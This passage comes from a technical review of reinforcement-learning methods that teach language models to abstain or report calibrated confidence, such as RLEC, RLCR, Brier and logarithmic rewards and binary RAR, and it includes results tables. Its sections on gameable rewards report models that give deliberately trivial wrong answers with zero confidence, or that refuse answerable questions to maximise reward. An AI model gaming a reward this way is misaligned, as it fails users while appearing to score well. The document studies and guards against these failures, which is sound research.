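The differences between rows show whether each model learned roughly the right threshold. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 should remove answers with an 83% to 91% chance of being right, and 88% of the answers removed were right. The step from 0 to 1 also fits, with 14% right against a predicted maximum of 50%, and the step from 2 to 5 is at the top of its predicted range. Only the step from 1 to 2 clearly misses its predicted range of 50% to 67%, since about 90% of the few answers it removed were right.

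The models also mostly declined problems they were likely to get wrong. The λ = 0 model correctly answered 34% of the problems that the λ = 1 model usually declined, compared with 88.5% of all problems.

A weak model trained with a high threshold can end up answering very few questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions from MedMCQA. With λ = 0, it got about half of them right. At λ = 2 it answered 21% of the questions and got 75.5% of its answers right. At λ = 5 it answered 7% and got 87% right, and at λ = 10 it answered almost none. The results were similar on MedQA, which it hadn't trained on. Abstaining is the right choice for the λ = 10 model under its rewards, because no version of this model reached the required 91% accuracy, even on the questions it chose to answer.

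Very large penalties can also stop training from working. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the λ = 20 model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The λ = 10 model's abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to about 10% by step 300.

### Combining the models

A developer who has trained several models can ask the most cautious one first and pass the question to the next model whenever one abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues call this cascading. On MATH, they compared it with a majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model.

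| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 alone | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 1 |
| λ = 1 alone | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 down to 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 down to 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 16 |

The full cascade scores within about a point of majority voting while using a tenth of the queries. The λ = 1 model alone does about as well as the cascade that stops at λ = 1, so cascading adds little to error reduction.

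Asking the same model again after it abstains can also help. On the logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% right with one attempt and 92.5% with up to 64, while abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong answers must therefore have risen from about 3% to 7%, so roughly four in five of the recovered answers were right. With a threshold of one half, the model shouldn't have declined most of these puzzles. Its abstentions seem to depend partly on whether the line of reasoning it tried worked. In a sample of 44 written refusals, 59% mentioned effort or time, in phrases such as "This is taking too long."

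### Training one model for every threshold

A set of models covers only the penalties its developer chose in advance. Wu and colleagues tried to train one model to handle any penalty. For each question, they drew a required confidence t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and penalized an error by t/(1−t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on competition mathematics.

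The model didn't learn to use t. Its refusal and error rates hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues blame the noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on MATH, drawing the error penalty λ from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. Abstention rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better overall. The explanation is that a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as if every error carried the average penalty. Training can therefore make good progress by teaching one average level of caution, and improves on that only if the model learns to adjust its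 caution to the stated penalty.

This makes Wu and colleagues' choice of thresholds especially awkward. The average of the penalty, t/(1−t), over all values of t from 0 to 1 is infinite, because the penalty grows without limit near 1. Without normalisation, a model that ignored t would do best to refuse everything.

### RLEC

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier failure came from the training method and that one model can learn every threshold. The main problem it identifies is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty unless a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For example, in a group of six abstentions and two wrong answers, each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the stated t is 0.1 or 0.9, although the penalties are 0.11 and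 9. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training, and doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

Without the division, the wrong answers in this example have advantages of −0.08 at t = 0.1 and −6.75 at t = 0.9. The model can now learn from the difference, but questions with high targets dominate the updates and make training unstable. He and colleagues' method, RLEC, deals with both problems as follows:

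1. For each question, it draws a target t between 0 and 0.9 and states it in the prompt. One question in ten has a target of exactly 0, with a binary reward.
2. It samples eight rollouts and checks whether each is right, wrong or an abstention.
3. It multiplies the usual rewards by (1−t)^b, so a right answer earns (1−t)^b, an error costs t(1−t)^(b−1), and an abstention still earns 0.
4. It subtracts the group's mean reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
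5. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 over the course of training.

The multiplier changes how much each target counts, but not whether answering or abstaining is better. If the model's answer is right with probability q, the average reward for answering is (1−t)^(b−1) × (q − t), which is positive exactly when q is above t. At the start, the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is 10 at t = 0.9 and 1.1 at t = 0.1. By the end, it is 1 for every target.

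He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with the necessary documents removed. When they restored the division by the standard deviation, the model stopped distinguishing the targets. Removing the division isn't enough, because the model also failed to distinguish the targets without it when b was fixed at 1. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply.

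Normalisation can't be the whole explanation for the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation either. Their run is close to RLEC with b fixed at 0, yet their model responded only weakly. They trained it for 150 steps, while RLEC's settings imply nearly 600. They also gave the penalty in the prompt and left the model to work out the threshold, whereas RLEC gives the required confidence directly. Either difference could matter, but neither paper tests them.

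### Following the number or learning average caution

RLEC's models abstain more often when the prompt states a higher required confidence. Averaged over eight test sets, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at t = 0.1 and 49% at t = 0.9. The abstention rate stayed almost the same for models trained with ordinary RLVR, TruthRL or Wu and colleagues' method. On AIME problems, abstention rose steadily as He and colleagues raised the target in steps of 0.01, and it kept rising up to 0.95, which is above the range used in training. As abstention rose, wrong answers fell much faster than right ones.

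The models do not always reach the accuracy the prompt asks for. The smaller model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the 0.9 target. Averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, He and colleagues find a shortfall of 1.3 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one when they pool all the questions, but the pooled figures give little weight to the small, difficult test sets. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the smaller model's shortfall was 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 after ordinary RLVR. RLEC reduced the penalty the model incurred for errors on that set, which suggests that the model declined more questions without getting much better at choosing which ones to decline.

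A second score gives 1−t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For the smaller model, ordinary RLVR scored 0.167 and RLEC 0.214. The version with b fixed at 1, which barely distinguished the targets, scored 0.198. So a model that had learned little more than a general level of caution achieved about two-thirds of the gain. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

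### Applying the threshold outside the model

After their first method failed, Wu and colleagues took t out of the prompt. Their model states a confidence along with its answer, and a program withholds the answer if that confidence is below t. To train the model, they average the threshold-based reward over all possible values of t. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 counts as given for every t up to 0.8 and as an abstention for every higher t, so overstating confidence exposes the model to penalties at thresholds where it should have abstained. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that, however the thresholds are weighted, as long as each has some weight, the model's expected reward is highest when it answers as well as it can and states its true chance of being right.

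On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard mathematics problems, one version of Wu and colleagues' model nearly met both numerical conditions for behavioural calibration. When it answered every problem, its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. The skill transferred only partly to SimpleQA, where the model got 6% of questions right. It stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 70% of the time, up from 56% before training, but a smoothed measure of its calibration error was still 0.46.

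He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, another method that trains a model to report its confidence. For the smaller model, they report a pooled shortfall of 9.0 points for RLCR and 1.3 for RLEC. However, they count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that met every other target but gave no answers at the highest, 0.9, would have a shortfall of exactly 9.0. RLCR has the same shortfall on three individual test sets where many questions should have been easy for it, including GSM8K, so it was probably too cautious at the highest target. On the score that counts both errors and missed answers, RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) and RLEC with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236).

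## Rewarding a stated confidence instead of a refusal

Wu and colleagues' second method is one of a family that leaves refusals out of training. The model answers every question and states a confidence, c, and a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold the deployer sets. This works only if c matches q, so the reward must be highest, on average, when the model reports its confidence honestly.

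### Why an honest report scores highest

As a reward, the Brier score is 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average value is

q(1 − (1−c)²) + (1−q)(1 − c²) = 1 − q(1−q) − (c − q)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals q, so a model gets its highest average score by reporting q. If q is 0.7, a model that reports 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, one that reports 0.9 scores 0.75, and one that reports 1 scores 0.70. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

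The Brier score is also closely related to the ternary reward. Take the payoffs that RLEC ends with, which are 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and average them over every t from 0 to 1, as Wu and colleagues did with theirs:

right answer: c − c²/2 = ½ − ½(1−c)²

wrong answer: −½c²

This reward is ½ for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus half the Brier penalty. At c = 0.8, a right answer gets 0.48 and a wrong one gets −0.32. Each rollout trains the model for all thresholds at once, whereas a rollout with a threshold stated in the prompt trains it only for that threshold.

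With the Brier score, GRPO can also learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.81 and one with a confidence of 0.2 loses 0.04, so the update favours the lower confidence.

### Why the Brier score needs a reward for being right

The Brier score alone gives a model a reason to give up on any question it isn't certain how to answer. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average, and even an honest 90% answer averages only 0.91. The model can score 1 by writing something certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

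Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They took a model that RLVR had brought to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

The remedy is to add a reward of α for a right answer. An honest report then earns 1 + (α−1)q + q² on average:

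| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

At α = ½, giving up scores higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below one half, so the reward in effect brings back abstention at that threshold. At α = 1, a better answer always scores higher, and Damani and colleagues prove that this weight is enough to guarantee this.

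Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, argue that the weight α should be above 1. At α = 1, a right answer reported with a confidence of 0 gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for the mistaken report, so it earns no more than a wrong answer. The model therefore gains nothing by getting the question right unless it also raises its confidence. If its chance of success and its confidence both rise from 0 to 10%, its expected reward increases by only 0.01 at α = 1, compared with 0.11 at α = 2.

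### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). It uses α = 1. The model reasons, gives an answer, explains what might be wrong with it, and then states its confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 32 rollouts per question, without a KL penalty or division by the standard deviation.

The training data were 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither. The table shows results on HotpotQA and averages over six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

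| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ternary reward | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
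| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly matches the accuracy of the binary reward and removes most of the calibration error on HotpotQA. The comparison with the ternary reward is less informative. The model trained with that reward had been rewarded for abstaining but never for stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence, so the result doesn't measure how well it abstains.

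The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. Asking the binary-reward model for the same analysis only lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, but its outputs were less than half as long.

On mathematics, RLCR again matched the binary reward's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model, which Damani and colleagues had trained to predict whether answers were right, had the same calibration error but a better ranking score (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR also reached 0.78 after a warm-up on 500 worked examples, but its accuracy on other subjects was then 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt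 warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

On unfamiliar questions, the trained model's calibration error was 0.21, about half that of the untrained model but still too high for a deployer to rely on a stated confidence of 90%. On some of these question sets, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%.

### Training the confidence separately

The incentive to give wrong answers disappears if training can't change the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer first, treats that answer as fixed, and uses PPO to train only the tokens that state the model's confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. Because training doesn't change the answer, the method needs no reward for answering correctly.

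Their reward was the logarithmic score, which is log c for a right answer and log(1−c) for a wrong one. The average reward, q log c + (1−q) log(1−c), has a slope of q/c − (1−q)/(1−c). The slope is zero at c = q, so this is also a proper scoring rule. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would receive a reward of minus infinity, so they kept the values used in the calculation slightly away from 0 and 1.

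Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA reduced its calibration error from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its ranking score from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe, a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations, had a similar calibration error but a lower ranking score, 0.82. Four other models also improved, though not equally. Calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.53 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B.

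Calibration transferred unevenly. On medical exam questions, calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA it didn't improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after), though the ranking score rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A model trained on QAMPARI, whose questions have several answers, stated a confidence for each answer, and its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08.

This method can't make the answers better, so a developer has to train for accuracy first. Damani and colleagues first trained a model with ordinary RLVR, then applied the Brier score only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08, but the ranking score was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that the RLVR model may be a poor starting point because its outputs vary less.

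*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trains both parts at once but rewards the reasoning for correctness and the confidence for calibration. The paper argues for separate rewards because the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. Such a model is more often right when it is more confident, so making its more confident outputs more likely raises accuracy but also raises average confidence, which is already too high. The proof holds accuracy fixed when it derives how to improve calibration, so it leaves out that higher accuracy itself makes a given level of confidence more justified.

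The method, DCPO, also changes the target for the stated confidence. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a model with a 30% chance of success gets a target of 0 or 1. The share of right answers in the group is a steadier estimate of that chance, and DCPO uses both this share and the result of the single answer. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%, while its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR in their mathematics runs, so the conflict between accuracy and calibration may depend on the model and the difficulty of the problems.

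### Which rewards a model can game

Tan and colleagues worked out in general when a reward of this kind encourages deliberate errors. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Neither honesty nor effort ever lowers the expected reward if three conditions hold:

1. The slopes of the two functions satisfy f′(c)/(c−1) = g′(c)/c at every c, which makes c = q the best report.
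2. That common value is never positive, so higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. As c approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The Brier score alone fails the third condition because, near c = 0, a right answer earns about 0 and a wrong one about 1. For RLCR, the ratio in the first condition is −2 everywhere, and the third condition only just holds, because both rewards approach 0 as c does. Tan and colleagues therefore find α = 1 safe, but they consider only confidences strictly between 0 and 1. Che and colleagues are concerned about c = 0 itself, so the two results are compatible.

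The logarithmic score fails the third condition no matter how large a fixed reward is added for right answers, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0. Setting a minimum confidence above 0 solves this if the added reward is large enough.

Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO under different rewards. The table gives accuracy on some of their test sets. To make the modified HotpotQA, they removed two source texts at random from each question.

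| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Brier, α = ½ | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Brier, α = 1 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Logarithmic, α = 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |

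When the reward for a correct answer was too small, the model sometimes gave up on every question and sometimes mainly on the hard ones, giving answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The second pattern is harder to notice, because overall accuracy may still look reasonable. The theory doesn't reliably predict when the model will give up. According to the theory, the model should have abandoned most of the hard BigMath problems at α = ½, but its accuracy on them hardly changed. Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the logarithmic score, which led the model to give up entirely on an artificial guessing task but not on HotpotQA.

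In the full results, accuracy was lower at α = 1 than with the correctness-only reward in nine of ten comparisons, by at most about two percentage points. The small loss might be due to the weak incentive on hard questions that Che and colleagues describe, but Tan and colleagues tested the Brier score only with weights up to 1.

Proper scoring rules also differ in which mistakes they penalize more. The Brier score penalizes a report that is 0.2 too high as much as one that is 0.2 too low. Tan and colleagues designed others that favor erring in one direction, and the models trained with them mostly erred in that direction, though some were still overconfident on average. The most cautious of these rules comes from averaging Kalai and colleagues' original payoffs evenly over all thresholds. It meets all three conditions, but the model trained with it reached only 29.2% accuracy on the hard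 DeepMath problems, so a reward that can't be gamed in theory may still be hard to train with.

### The repair for blanket refusal

Che and colleagues recommend training a model to state its confidence when a penalty for errors has driven it to refuse nearly everything, including questions it can still answer. A model that can abstain, and almost always does, rarely samples an answer, so it gets little signal that answering would earn more reward. A model that must always answer and state its confidence can't get stuck this way.

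They tested the repair on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, with α = 2 and RLOO. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier penalty of 0.05. Within ten steps of training with the ternary reward, both models had almost stopped answering questions they could answer correctly, although the larger one recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

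In these runs, a linear probe read the model's confidence from its internal state after the prompt, before it answered. For the smaller model, Che and colleagues identify the probe as the bottleneck, since it started at 47% coverage on questions the model got right more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that they haven't tested confidence stated in words. Their runs support keeping refusals out of training, but don't show that a model's own report would work as well as the probe.

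### Does stated confidence track correctness?

Kumaran (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it would. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, he argues that a model's stated confidence mostly indicates whether the model will stand by its answer. He had models answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Later he showed each model its own answer and asked whether to give it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

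He first tested four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to 80% for the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Stated confidence predicted which answers the model would later keep much better than it predicted which were correct. The median gap was 13 percentage points when models stated confidence in ten labelled levels and 20 points when they gave a number from 0 to 100. For option probabilities, it was only 2 points. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

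Kumaran recognises that this gap could arise even if confidence reflected only evidence about the answer. If a model keeps an answer whenever its confidence is above some level, confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness. He therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but was hardly better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, he also shifted the internal activations along a direction associated with stated confidence, which changed how often the model abstained.

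If confidence behaved the same way after training, a program that withheld low-confidence answers would mostly withhold those the model would have declined anyway, whether or not they were right. Training may change this, because Kumaran tested models as released, while RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* score each stated confidence against whether the answer was right. Che and colleagues make this point about their own reward, but their probe doesn't test it. *Rewarding Doubt* provides better evidence, because its model did state its confidence in words, and the ranking rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Training can evidently make such reports much more informative about correctness.

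RLCR's stated confidence is not always the best signal available. Damani and colleagues also averaged the probabilities that the binary-reward model gave to the tokens of its answer. On HotpotQA, this average ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence (0.72 against 0.69), although the probabilities were far too high to use without adjustment. On the six other datasets, stated confidence ranked answers better (0.68 against 0.60).

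## Rewarding factual accuracy in long answers

A short answer is right, wrong or missing, but a biography may contain thirty factual claims, some right and some wrong. It has no single reference answer, because many biographies of the same person would be equally good. A model can also avoid errors by writing less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, and one with thirty claims has none only 21% of the time.

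### From text to a score

Most methods follow a procedure introduced by FActScore, a 2023 test of generated biographies:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each a single piece of information.
2. A search engine or other retriever finds passages that bear on each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts into one number.

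The usual formula is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total. An answer with one claim and an answer with fifty both score 1 if all their claims are right. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, would distinguish them, but nobody has a list of all the relevant facts. VeriScore, a later version of the procedure that uses web search, instead sets a target number of supported claims, equal to the median number of claims in answers from the models under comparison. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing which models were compared could shift the combined score for identical answers by more than 0.1.

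The procedure is also slow, which is a problem because training requires a score for every rollout. VeriScore's original code took about two minutes per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, using 32 GPUs for the checking alone.

### Precision, detail and relevance

In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and continued with a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but mostly irrelevant. Their reward therefore has three parts:

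reward = F/(T+1) + λ log(1+F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. R is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. Here λ is the weight on detail, not the penalty for a wrong answer. Badly formatted outputs get a reward of −1.

The first part of the reward sets a threshold for each new claim. Adding a claim raises the average score only if its probability of being supported is greater than the answer's current score, F/(T+1). An answer with 12 supported claims out of 19 scores 0.6, so another claim is worth adding if it is more than 60% likely to be supported. An answer with no claims scores 0, so a first claim is always worth adding. This part of the reward therefore teaches a model to leave doubtful claims out of an answer, but never to decline a question.

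The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with Dr. GRPO after a warm-up on worked examples. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
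| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term corrected this but slightly lowered precision. The paper's main model uses only the precision and relevance terms. It still gives more supported claims than the starting model, perhaps because the 1 in the denominator already rewards detail. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, and ten out of ten score 0.91.

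Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this and four other methods. They used a tenth of the original training, and precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas the published rise was from 25.9% to 47.1%. They acknowledge that this tests the smaller amount of training, not the method itself. They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. The trained model made at least one such claim in 36% of its biographies, but the other models that wrote long answers did so in 36% to 46% of theirs, so this run doesn't show that training increased irrelevant claims.

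### Binary retrieval-augmented reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the claim-by-claim score with a single verdict on the whole answer. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) works as follows:

1. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each question, using an existing response as the search query.
2. For each rollout, a retriever picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
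3. A judging model, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer and the passages together and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

The judge reads the passages once instead of once per claim, which makes scoring two to four times faster. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, describes the signal as sparse but robust. It is sparse because a long answer with even one error gets no reward, so more groups contain no successful answer to learn from.

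Chen, Asai and colleagues used GRPO to train two models on factual requests from real users. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The second column gives the share of claims that were wrong, averaged over biographies and descriptions of other people, places and things. The third gives the share of wrong answers to short questions, averaged over PopQA, which covers well-known and obscure subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model rates the answers above those of a fixed reference model.

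| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality, rated by a judging model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The paper reports the fall from 61.9% to 37.5% as a 39.3% reduction in hallucination. On long answers, binary RAR was only three points better than VeriScore for this model, though it was nine points better for Qwen3-4B. Its larger advantages for the 8-billion-parameter model were on short questions and in preserving answer quality. The comparison may be unfair to continuous scores, because Chen, Asai and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and such a term kept the win rate up in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments.

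Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the benefit of binary RAR comes from both judging the whole answer and giving no partial credit. A binary reward that gave 1 whenever VeriScore was above 0.5 still lowered answer quality, as did a rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge that binary RAR used.

The trained model wrote less, mostly by leaving out incorrect claims. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

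### Why the model doesn't refuse everything

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. Errors earn 0, which puts the abstention threshold at 1, so abstaining has the higher expected reward unless the model is certain of its answer. A model that only maximised this reward could refuse every question and still earn the maximum.

Abstaining doesn't earn a higher reward than answering correctly, however, so the reward doesn't favor replacing right answers with abstentions. In a GRPO group containing only right answers and abstentions, every advantage is 0. In a group that also contains errors, right answers and abstentions have the same positive advantage.

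Between right answers and abstentions, the KL penalty then favours whichever the starting model produced more often. For a single question, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Errors almost disappear, while the ratio of right answers to abstentions stays the same. A model that starts with 60% right answers, 38% errors and 2% abstentions should end with 97% right answers and 3% abstentions. One that starts with 1% right answers, 94% errors and 5% abstentions should end with 17% right answers and 83% abstentions. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it rarely answered correctly, even though nobody labelled those questions.

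The results on short questions roughly fit this. When instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the trained Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, it abstained on 27.5% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. (The abstract describes these drops as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but they are percentage points.) When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so training had not made it less able to answer.

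The trained model fell well short of the theoretical result, since 60% of the PopQA answers it still gave were wrong. The theory also doesn't predict that a model can learn to write very short, uninformative answers, as one did with β = 0.001. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The formula gives practically the same final policy for both values, so the stronger penalty must have helped by restraining the model during training. As a further safeguard, Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if performance on any of ten general tests fell by more than 10%.

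### Paying for what the answer should contain

Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty. Their long-answer reward is 1 if a reference text supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for bad formatting. A refusal that loses the full 0.2 for lack of information would still earn 0.8. A detailed answer therefore needs more than an 80% chance of containing no errors to have a higher expected reward than a refusal.

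Their Qwen3-4B model learned to refuse about 30% of requests for biographies. The share of its biographical claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Each answer therefore had about six correct claims on average, up from five. When the model answered from a supplied document, correct claims fell from about seven per answer to four, so the same caution made it omit useful information that was in the document.

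A later paper by much of the same team addresses this loss. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, give each training question a rubric, a checklist of the points a good answer should cover. Two language models write separate checklists and a third merges them, marking each point as required or optional. Coverage, C, rises from 0 to 0.8 as the answer covers the required points, and the optional points supply the rest. The full reward is

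reward = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R

where G is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's. A reply that makes no claims, but is long enough to avoid a separate penalty for very short answers, earns 0.5. Leaving R aside, an answer that covers all the required points earns more on average if it has at least a 36% chance of being fully supported. With G as the only reward, the chance would have to be 100%.

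They compared the rewards on Qwen3-4B and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives the Qwen result, then the Llama result. The first three columns are averages over four tests of factual support, and the last column is the share of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed model.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing wins |
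|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% / 21% | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 | 21% / 5% |
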